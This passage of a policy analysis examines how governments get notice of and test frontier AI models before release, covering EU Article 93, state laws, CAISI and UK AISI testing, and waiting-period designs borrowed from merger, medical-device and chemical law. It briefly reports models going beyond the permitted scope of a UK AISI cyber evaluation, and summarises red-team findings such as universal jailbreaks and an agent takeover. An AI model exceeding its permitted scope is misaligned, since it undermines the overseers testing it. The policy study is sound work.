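The European Commission has the strongest power. Under *Article 93*, it may "request" that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the American government's request in June, but a developer that refuses an Article 93 request risks a fine. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

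Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the Union. The article sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model, although these measures are harsher. They need only be necessary and appropriate.

Article 93 also leaves open whether the Commission can restrict a model that is not yet on the market. If it can, an early notification could lead to a delay before release, which would be a veto in the sense used so far. This is unlikely in most cases because the reports are due too late for the Commission to have the evidence before launch, except in rare cases. The Commission is better placed to act once the model is on the market, unless the developer has published the weights.

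A developer can also offer commitments in talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can then make them binding by decision. A company that fears a recall has good reason to start such talks before it launches, so the recall power may influence the release even though it applies later. Unlike Washington's improvised process, this one requires a formal decision under a published law before a commitment becomes binding.

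### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Because the developer can release the report and the model together, state officials are not guaranteed any advance warning.

The private reports under SB 53 have other triggers. Developers must submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A quarterly summary could alert officials to a coming release, but only if the company already uses the model internally and submits the summary before the release.

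Large developers must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The developer still makes that decision.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar quarterly summaries, which remain confidential, and its rule on frameworks repeats California's wording on internal use almost exactly. None of the provisions that Charnock and colleagues cite from either state requires notice a set number of days before a release, but because they write about internal use, their list is not a complete account of what New York requires at launch. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, and the California and New York provisions do not show whether it requires earlier notice.

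### The federal reporting rule that ended in January 2025

The federal government once had a reporting rule that applied much earlier in a model's life. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, very large models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

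Until the department set its own criteria, the rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report planned training runs, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. The results had to cover, among other dangers, biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and the possibility of a model copying itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

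The threshold used computing power because officials can know it in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) points out that people often discover what a model can do only after training or even after deployment. The paper also describes how the duty to share test results could grow into a "release gate", with regulators deciding whether to authorise the deployment of risky models.

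President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anything of the kind had happened. Executive Order 14409 later invited developers to share information but did not require it. A reporting duty created by executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it. That is a concern for anyone who relies on the reports, though it may reassure people who fear that reporting will turn into licensing.

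### What a useful notice contains

None of the duties described above guarantees that officials will get detailed information in time for patching and warnings. The Article 52 notification comes early but lacks the necessary detail. Most of that detail is in the Model Report, which comes too late.

A useful notice starts with the planned release date, which tells officials how long they have. Because plans change, the Code treats what developers tell the AI Office about future business as subject to change. A two-week delay does not harm defenders, but a developer that brings the date forward needs to send an update at once.

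Officials also need to know the release stage, because a preview for twenty security firms calls for much less preparation than a launch to all paying customers. If the developer intends to publish the weights, the repairs have to be made before publication.

Capability results have to be specific. An agency can do little with a report that a model is "strong at cybersecurity", but it knows whom to call if the developer reports that the model broke into a named dispensing program in seven out of ten attempts. The agency also needs to know how hard the testers tried, since a model that fails with an hour of computing time may succeed with a day's. The Code addresses this by requiring developers to compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers have drawn out as much of the model's ability as they can.

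The notice should then describe the safeguards and their known weaknesses. If the model refuses requests about the dispensing program, officials will want to know whether anyone has tried to get round the refusal and how long it took.

Information about unresolved risks is probably the hardest to obtain, because a developer has little reason to volunteer what it could not test or has not fixed. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to state when their justification for release would no longer hold. A developer might write that its safety case assumes customers cannot connect the model to certain hacking tools. Officials would then know to watch for such connections after launch, even if the developer is confident they won't happen.

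### Telling everyone or telling officials alone

A developer can publish its notice or send it to an agency in confidence. If it publishes, officials have no chance to privately suggest another date before the plan is public. They can still ask for a delay afterwards, but customers and journalists will notice if a launch announced for day 30 doesn't happen, and someone will have to explain why. If the notice is confidential, outsiders can't see that the date has moved. Altman's memo to his staff reached the press, which is largely why the public knows that the government approved OpenAI's preview customers one by one.

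Information that companies publish about their systems also reaches customers, who can use it when choosing a product, and outside researchers, who can look for mistakes in it. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour a "trust but verify" approach, would begin by requiring companies to publish this information and having their safety claims independently checked.

A public notice cannot safely include the details that defenders need most. A list of unrepaired flaws in hospital software would help attackers at least as much as hospitals, and so would a description of how to bypass a safeguard. Charnock and colleagues think companies can usually describe how they train a model to behave well without exposing specific vulnerabilities. Details of monitoring systems and of the classifiers that screen for misuse are more dangerous to publish, because attackers could learn to evade those systems.

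Commercial rivalry is another reason to keep some information private. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company publicly reports moving much of its computing power to internal AI research, competitors may speed up their own. They recommend publishing summaries and sending the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators through secure channels.

This division keeps a private channel for the subjects that give officials the best reasons to ask for a delay, but narrows it. If the planned date, release stage and general results are public, confidential reporting can be limited to flaws and weaknesses, and outsiders can at least see whether the launch happens as planned.

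### Models that stay inside the company

Release notices don't cover internal use. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for tasks that shape its own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or generating training data. They include models that customers can also use, because such a model may have far more freedom and access inside the company than customers give it.

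They found that SB 53 and the European Code both cover internal use without specifying what developers should disclose about it. They propose a list of questions on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, and would give priority to four that they think carry little cost or risk for companies:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
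- what safeguards apply to internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and by what method.

The question about abilities could give officials their earliest useful warning of a release. If a company has an internal model that is far better at hacking than anything it sells, that model may well be its next product.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. If companies reported only quarterly, one could start using a model just after one report and release it before the next. Requiring reports on significant changes closes that gap, but each company has to judge for itself which changes are significant, and Charnock and colleagues concede that frequent changes could lead to rushed or improper reports.

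They also accept that outsiders will find it hard to check what a company writes. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because SB 53 makes developers publish a framework that regulators can use against them if their claims prove false. This seems optimistic, since someone must first discover that a claim is false, and few outsiders can see inside these companies.

Even an honest report may miss important problems. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. If Anthropic did not know about them, it could not have reported them.

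## Government testing before release

Government testers with pre-release access can check a developer's claims for themselves and look for dangers that the developer missed.

In the hospital example, an agency with access can repeat the developer's attempts to break into the dispensing program, give the model more time or better tools, and test it on other programs that hospitals use. The agency may find that the attack works only on an old version of the program, or that it also works on three other programs, and hospitals would need different advice in each case.

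Government testers may also know more than the developer about some dangers, such as how foreign intelligence services break into networks. They can use that knowledge in a test without sharing it with the developer.

### From the agreement to the developer's decision

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement, though some American bills would make testing compulsory. The developer then gives the testers a model that often differs from the one customers will get. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

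Testers need versions of a model without safeguards because a refusal to write an attack is little evidence of whether the model could write one. These versions let testers measure how much harm the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. Testers also need the version with safeguards to find out how hard they are to bypass.

Testers can do more if they also see how the safeguards work. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025, the company gave it unreleased prototypes of its safeguard systems and test models without safeguards, CyberScoop reported. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan make ChatGPT Agent an AI fortress*, the institute could also see ChatGPT Agent's internal reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer. A tester who can read this text may learn why an attack failed and adjust the next one.

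Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer, which decides whether to repair a flaw, strengthen a safeguard, delay the release or go ahead without changes. NIST describes the results of its agreements as "voluntary product improvements".

### The American and British testers

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate their models before and after release. It had renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect instructions from the Secretary of Commerce and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

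By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total is evidence of CAISI's experience, but it also includes assessments made after release. NIST did not give separate figures, so it is unclear how often officials saw a model in time to prepare for it.

Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's testing. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security specialists that CAISI convenes from several agencies. An expert on weapons or computer intrusion can therefore help with a test without moving to the Commerce Department. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

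The British government set up UK AISI in 2023. It is the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates frontier models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It has no power over releases, and its access depends on voluntary agreements with developers, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* explains. The institute can't require a developer to provide a model.

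UK AISI nevertheless had early access to most of the important models of 2026. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

### What testing has changed

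The best-documented case is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. CAISI's researchers then combined them with a known technique that corrupts the information an agent relies on, and took over another user's agent in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's own account.

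This case is good evidence for giving government testers access to models rather than relying on notice from developers. OpenAI's engineers would have left the vulnerabilities out of a notice or described them as harmless.

UK AISI and other outside testers tried to get ChatGPT Agent to help with biological misuse despite its safeguards. VentureBeat reports that red teams found seven "universal" exploits, meaning attacks that work across many requests, and that OpenAI used outside testers' findings to make fixes before launch. OpenAI had also recruited 16 researchers with relevant doctorates, who submitted 110 attacks, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the government's testers.

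US CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks, before the company deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the findings helped it strengthen its protections. Testing successive versions can show whether a repair failed or opened a new gap, which a single round of tests would not reveal.

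NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that both companies made concrete security improvements as a result of the institutes' work, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details. Companies choose which findings to publicise, and they have more reason to publicise a flaw they fixed quickly than one they chose not to fix.

All these cases involve repairs to a product or its safeguards. No developer in these cases reports postponing a launch or withholding a model from some customers because of a finding by CAISI or UK AISI. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, but officials asked for this before CAISI had run its additional tests, and they have published no finding that explains the request.

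Fable 5 is a more awkward case for supporters of testing because Amazon's researchers found the technique that led to its restriction, even though government testers had examined the model before release. Those testers may have missed the technique or thought it minor. No team can try every way to phrase a request, so a few weeks of testing will always leave some for others to find.

For many other models, the public record shows only that testing took place. The minister told the Lords that the institute used Mythos and Fable "to identify risks in advance", but did not describe any risk or what Anthropic did about it. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the government's reply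 that it does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested. Confidentiality encourages companies to share, but it prevents outsiders from judging the value of most testing.

Testing can create problems of its own, so a government that tests dangerous models needs to contain them as carefully as their developers do. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models and another company's had sometimes gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation by UK AISI. The evaluation began in simulated networks on 25 July, and the institute told OpenAI about the incidents on 3 August. OpenAI then set out plans for clearer incident-reporting procedures.

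### Late results and too few testers

Because testing is voluntary, a developer can release a model before testing is finished. Testers may need more than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 offers them. If they discover on day 28 that a model can attack hospital software, they may want another two weeks to find out which versions of the software are vulnerable. If the developer releases the model on day 30, it gets the full results too late to use them for the launch. If it waits, testing has delayed the release even though no official refused permission.

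An understaffed agency can delay a release as long as a hostile one can. The public record contains no clear case of a test running past a planned launch date. The closest is GPT-5.6, whose release officials asked OpenAI to limit while they were still building their testing framework, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

CAISI's staff already have a lot to do. They work with five large American developers, help develop standards and evaluate Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro. TRAINS can bring in experts from elsewhere, but they have other jobs. If two developers plan launches for the same week, CAISI may have to choose which model to test thoroughly. The other developer can then either wait or release its model with less testing.

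CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Arvind Raman, director of NIST since 30 June, took over as acting head of CAISI while continuing to run NIST, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

CAISI's place in the government's cyber work was also in doubt. The White House did not name CAISI among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. If CAISI learns that a model can attack the hospitals' software, it has to get that information to the people organising the repairs, which takes longer with every extra step.

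### Secret criteria and results that pass for approval

A developer can act only on the findings it receives. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, and Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) also notes that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA director decide when to share classified assessments with developers.

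If CAISI tells a company that two flaws let an attacker take over an agent, the company can fix them. If the NSA tells it only that a model has crossed a classified threshold, the company can't check the result for mistakes or work out which change would bring the model back under the threshold. It would also struggle to judge whether a request for a delay was reasonable.

Budd supports the NSA's involvement. He asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to publish research where possible, partly because outside researchers can build on it and CAISI's public reports have warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Publication would also help outsiders tell whether officials who ask for a delay have evidence of danger.

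Even public test results can be misunderstood. They show what particular testers found in a limited time and can't certify that a model is safe. But developers have an interest in citing good results, as Anthropic did when it defended Fable 5.

If customers and journalists come to treat a favourable test result as approval, developers may hesitate to launch without one. The agency would expect blame if a model it had praised later caused harm, so it may become reluctant to give favourable results or may keep asking for more tests. Something like this had begun with GPT-5.6, which launched widely after extra testing and a reported "green light".

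A good test result does not protect a developer the way formal approval might. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 even though CAISI's researchers reportedly thought well of its safeguards. A developer could therefore wait for a favourable result and still face a restriction after launch.

### The removal of Collin Burns

Political pressure on the tester is a further risk. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his post as director of CAISI. The White House pushed him out four days after he started, because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration, according to The Hill, as cited by PYMNTS. The Washington Post also reported that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

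*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through onboarding when the Commerce Department chose Fall instead. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. This statement gives no reason for the change, so it does not contradict the newspapers' account of the motive.

It is reasonable to be cautious about appointing a former Anthropic employee to head a testing agency. He may favour the company, and its rivals may suspect him of it even if he doesn't. But the agency can deal with this conflict of interest by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic. Removing him because Anthropic had quarrelled with the White House would give his successors a reason to worry about how the White House will react to their findings on the company.

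There is no public evidence that anyone changed a CAISI test result for political reasons. But if CAISI does not publish its results, outsiders would be unlikely to notice such a change, and a developer on bad terms with the administration may doubt that it will get a fair test.

### The request to test in the United States first

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House's ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

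The American official explained that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models. "Because they're American companies", the official said, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which quotes the official, reports that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request by withholding Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

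It is unclear why Anthropic had not given UK AISI the model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it did not have the model, but Anthropic had said at launch that no organisation outside the United States had it. The Greek news site enikos.gr reported in *ΗΠΑ* that Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report.

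The security argument for letting American testers go first has some force. Each additional copy of an unguarded model is another that spies could steal, and American agencies may want to repair their own systems before anyone else learns what the model can do. But British hospitals may run the same software and would hear about its flaws later. The two institutes also worked together on the OpenAI and Anthropic tests of 2025, and such joint work is harder if one has to wait for the other. If American testers took the first 25 days of a 30-day period, UK AISI would have five days left before release.

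Even a few days can matter to a government that fixes weaknesses quickly. In a speech reported by The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country's central vulnerability-monitoring service had cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

The administration dropped the request in October after British lobbying. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give UK AISI early access "without running afoul" of the administration, in the words of The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Business Standard had called the original message a request, but by October NDTV Profit was describing a policy that "required White House approval first". Nobody had cited a law requiring such approval.

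The next day, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said he had worked to "retain" access, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost it more widely. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said he was confident about the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

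## Waiting periods and what happens when the government does not answer

Government testers are guaranteed time before a release only if a law reserves it, as a waiting period does. Officials cannot block the release, but they gain some control over its timing because the developer must wait while they test the model, warn people at risk and argue for changes.

How much control a waiting period gives the government depends on how long it lasts, who may extend it, and what the developer may do if the government does not answer in time.

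The right length for a waiting period depends on what officials need the time for. In the hospital example, the software's maker needs 40 days for repairs. A 45-day wait would give it enough time, but a 21-day wait would leave 19 days of repairs to do after release. Developers of harmless models would have to wait just as long, however. Lawmakers can let officials end the wait early for such models, but developers would then have to ask officials for a favour.

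Officials who can extend the wait can use that power to bargain. Suppose the law sets a 30-day wait and lets the agency add another 30 days whenever it likes. The developer has booked its launch for day 30. On day 25 an official mentions that the agency won't need an extension if the model refuses requests about the dispensing program. The developer may well agree, because a month's delay would be worse for it than adding the safeguard. The official has obtained a condition the law does not authorise.

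If a developer may release its model when the agency has not answered by the deadline, officials have to act before then to have any effect. If the developer must keep waiting, officials can block the model by doing nothing, without giving reasons or issuing a refusal that the developer could appeal. American courts can order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, but such a lawsuit can easily take longer than a model stays at the frontier.

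American law has used different combinations of these settings for decades in fields far from AI.

| System | Length | Who may extend it | If officials do not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARN Act (mass layoffs) | 60 days | Nobody | The layoff may go ahead |
| Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (large mergers) | Usually 30 days | The agencies, by demanding more documents; after that, a court | The merger may go ahead, but the agencies can still sue |
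| Self-certification (new futures contracts) | One business day | The regulator, in limited cases | Trading may begin |
| Section 510(k) (medical devices), before the 1990 Act | 90 days | The regulator, by asking for more information | Sales may begin |
| Section 510(k), since the 1990 Act | 90 days | The regulator, by asking for more information | The manufacturer must keep waiting |
| Toxic Substances Control Act (new chemicals), before the 2016 amendment | 90 days | The regulator, by up to 90 days | Production may begin |
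| Toxic Substances Control Act, since the 2016 amendment | 90 days | The regulator, by up to 90 days | The company must keep waiting |

### Layoffs: 60 days that no official can extend

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 generally applies to employers with at least 100 full-time workers. They may not order a plant closing or mass layoff until 60 days after giving written notice to the workers or their union, the state's unit for helping laid-off workers, and the head of the local government. State officials can use the time to arrange retraining and job placement before workers' wages stop.

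The employer may give shorter notice in cases such as a natural disaster or a sudden event that it could not reasonably have foreseen. It must still give as much notice as it can and explain why the notice is short. Officials do not have to reply, and a reply would have no legal effect. The Act also bars federal courts from stopping a closing or layoff for lack of notice.

An employer that breaks the rule owes each worker back pay and benefits for the days of notice it failed to give, up to 60. It may also owe a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to tell the local government. An employer willing to pay these amounts can therefore close a factory without notice.

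That remedy suits layoffs because lost wages are much of the harm that notice is meant to soften. It would work badly for a dangerous AI model, because paying hospitals after an early release would not give them back the days they needed for repairs. An AI law modelled on the WARN Act would need a penalty large enough to deter early release, or would have to let a court delay the release until the waiting period ends. Such an order would not be a veto as long as it expired with the period.

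### Mergers: the agency has to persuade a judge

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. They must then wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is making a public cash offer for the other company's shares. If neither agency acts during the wait, the companies may merge, but the Act still lets the agencies challenge the merger later.

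An agency that wants more time can send a "second request" for documents and data. The wait then lasts until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied or, for a cash offer, ten days after the buyer has. Only a court can extend it further. An agency that wants to stop the merger has to persuade a federal judge to block it, much as Anthropic has proposed for AI models.

Congress thus gave the agencies plenty of visibility but no veto. In practice, they can still delay a merger for a long time. Companies may need months to answer a second request. Under the FTC's 2018 model timing agreement, they also promise not to merge until 60 to 90 days after complying with the request. Dechert, a law firm that tracks major merger investigations, found that these investigations take about 11 months on average.

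A company may also withdraw its notice and refile it, which gives the agency another 30 days without a second request. Companies make these concessions voluntarily to avoid a costly demand for documents or a lawsuit filed before the agency has heard all their arguments.

The agencies send second requests in only about 2% of merger cases. Because they can extend the waiting period in those cases, the standard period can be short. The agencies must persuade a judge to block a merger, but this protects only companies that can wait for the ruling, and some abandon a merger once an agency threatens to sue. AI developers would be in a weaker position than most merging companies because models become outdated so quickly.

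In August 2021 the FTC began sending letters to some companies whose waiting period was about to end, warning that its investigation was still open and that they would merge at their own risk. The letters gave the FTC no new legal powers, but an AI developer that received a similar letter on day 29 might well postpone its launch.

### Futures contracts: one business day

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates the exchanges that trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. An exchange once needed the CFTC's approval for every new type of contract. Since the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, it can itself certify that a contract complies with the law. Under the CFTC's rules, the agency must receive the certification by the start of the business day before trading begins.

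One day is too short for a serious review, so the system relies on what the CFTC can do afterwards, such as suspending a contract while it pursues an exchange for a false certification. Exchanges that want reassurance can still ask for approval in advance, which takes at least 45 days unless the CFTC acts sooner.

A short formal wait still leaves room for longer informal talks. Before exchanges certified the first Bitcoin futures in December 2017, they held extensive discussions with the CFTC and agreed to change the contracts. The CFTC got these changes even though it had no power to approve the contracts. Exchanges deal with the CFTC constantly and have good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

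The exception to self-certification concerns contracts that pay out depending on an event. If such a contract involves war, terrorism, gaming or certain other subjects, the CFTC may review it for 90 days and may prohibit it as contrary to the public interest. In June 2023 the exchange Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, and the CFTC prohibited them that September. A federal judge ruled a year later that the agency had exceeded its authority, and an appeals court refused to keep the contracts off the market while the CFTC appealed. Kalshi was able to offer them before the November 2024 election, about 16 months after its filing.

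The courts limited the CFTC's power, and Kalshi still had a product to sell when it won. But an AI developer that won a similar case after 16 months would probably be releasing an obsolete model.

### Medical devices: how the 1990 Act ended release on silence

In 1976 Congress added section 510(k) to the law on food, drugs and medical devices. It requires a manufacturer to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before selling a new device. The FDA uses that time to check whether the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If not, the manufacturer normally needs full approval, which requires much stronger evidence.

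Before 1990, a manufacturer that heard nothing from the FDA within 90 days could start selling its device. The FDA could keep the device off the market by replying within that time that it was not equivalent, so the arrangement was never purely a notice requirement.

The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 changed this by adding a definition. A device now counts as substantially equivalent only if it has the same intended use as the older device and the government "by order has found" that its technology meets the test. A manufacturer therefore cannot sell the device until the government issues that order. The 90 days stayed in the law and the procedure is still called "premarket notification", so the change is not apparent from the name or the deadline.

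In 1995, the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined review times. It found that they were stable from 1989 to 1991, rose sharply in 1992 and 1993, and fell to a median of 152 days in 1994, which was still higher than before the rise.

The new default cannot explain all of this increase. Times did not rise in the first year after the Act, and Congress was also pressing the FDA in the early 1990s to examine devices more strictly. But the new default did make manufacturers wait for the FDA to respond, whereas under the old rule they could have started selling on day 90 if it had not replied.

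A power of approval also does not guarantee a thorough review. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, concluded that the FDA's 510(k) process for clearing medical devices was generally not designed to determine whether a device is safe and effective. Under this process, the FDA mostly compares a device with an older one, which may have reached the market with little evidence. Patients and doctors may still take FDA clearance as proof of safety.

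### New chemicals: missing the deadline now costs the agency a fee

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 originally worked much like a waiting period. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it began making or importing a new chemical. The EPA could extend the period by up to another 90 days for good cause. If it took no action, the company could begin.

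The EPA could propose an order to restrict a chemical it knew too little about. But if the company objected, the order did not take effect and the EPA had to ask a court for an injunction. Congress's auditors reported in 2005 that the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,600 of the 32,000 new chemicals submitted to it, or 11%.

They also reported the EPA's estimate that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The law did not require companies to run such tests for a notice, and a company that sent little information could still start production if the EPA did not object in time. Allowing release when the government does not answer therefore works poorly without a rule on what a notice must contain.

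Congress reversed the default in June 2016 with the Lautenberg Act. The EPA must now review every new chemical and formally determine its risk before production can begin. If the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but it still has to make the determination, and the company still has to wait for it.

By early 2017 more than 600 chemicals were waiting for review, about twice the usual number, according to the EPA. EPA officials estimated that they had typically finished these reviews within 90 days less than 10% of the time, Congress's auditors reported in 2023. The auditors blamed gaps in workforce planning. The 2016 amendment had also added work by requiring the EPA to reach a conclusion about chemicals it could once have let through without one.

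In both cases Congress kept the 90-day period but took away the right to go ahead when it ended. Congress was reasonably concerned that dangerous products could reach the market because an official had run out of time. The same reasoning could easily persuade legislators after a serious AI accident.

### OpenAI's framework: a compulsory evaluation with a deadline

OpenAI proposed its own version of a waiting period in a June 2026 blueprint for federal law. Khan (2026) reproduces and criticises the text in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

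Under the blueprint, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them.

OpenAI asks for a "defined statutory timeline" for the evaluation but does not propose a length or provide for an extension. If CAISI misses the deadline because of limits such as too few staff or too little hardware, the developer may release the model "without penalty". OpenAI has an obvious interest in that rule, but Congress chose the same default for mergers.

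Khan objects that the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI is busiest. She accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its release. But she thinks disclosure and liability are too weak for the worst dangers, because a lawsuit does not undo a catastrophe. She suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload, or giving it a time-limited extension when it is late.

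Suppose two developers submit models on the same day, the deadline is 30 days, and CAISI has the staff to test only one model at a time, with each test taking 25 days. It finishes the first model on day 25. The second developer may release its model on day 30, after five days of testing. One 20-day extension would let CAISI finish the second model on day 50. But if a third developer also submitted a model that day, CAISI would need until day 75, and one extension would not be enough.

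An extension can therefore cover an occasional rush but not a permanent shortage of testers. Khan notes that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. She expects the main difficulties at that level of funding to be the salaries of scarce experts and the cost of classified computing facilities, since evaluations take relatively little computing power.

A deadline also lets a developer stall until it passes. The developer could give the testers a faulty connection for three weeks, then release the model on day 30 and blame CAISI for being late. The blueprint excuses developers when CAISI's constraints cause the delay, so a statute would have to deal separately with delays that developers cause.

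One option is to start the waiting period only when the testers have working access. But if CAISI alone decides when access is adequate, it can delay a release by repeatedly finding something missing. The FDA already stops its review clock this way when it requests more information. A published list of what the developer must supply, and a short deadline for CAISI to report anything missing, would make it harder for either side to stall.

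### The Senate bills: 21 days, then 45

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed two different waiting periods within a few months. His Secure A.I. Development Act of July 2026 would make developers give the NSA a model's weights and details of how to run it at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A company that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

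At the minimum rate, a developer that kept a model on the market for a year in breach of the rule would pay $36.5 million. A leading developer might well pay that to beat a rival. The WARN Act has the same weakness, and the bill's fine would deter large companies only if courts set it well above the minimum.

The bill also covers a wide range of models. Its definition includes any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security or public health (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Almost any capable open model could meet that test after further training. A cautious developer would submit its model and wait 21 days even if it thought the danger was remote.

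PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that Warner introduced a second bill in September with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board and require access to a model 45 days before release. That is long enough for the 40 days of hospital repairs if the testers find the flaw in the first five days.

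A duty to give testers access 45 days before release is, by itself, similar to the WARN Act. The developer chooses the release date and may release the model then even if the testers have not finished. The duty would become a form of approval if the law also required the board to clear the model or let the board restart the 45 days.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

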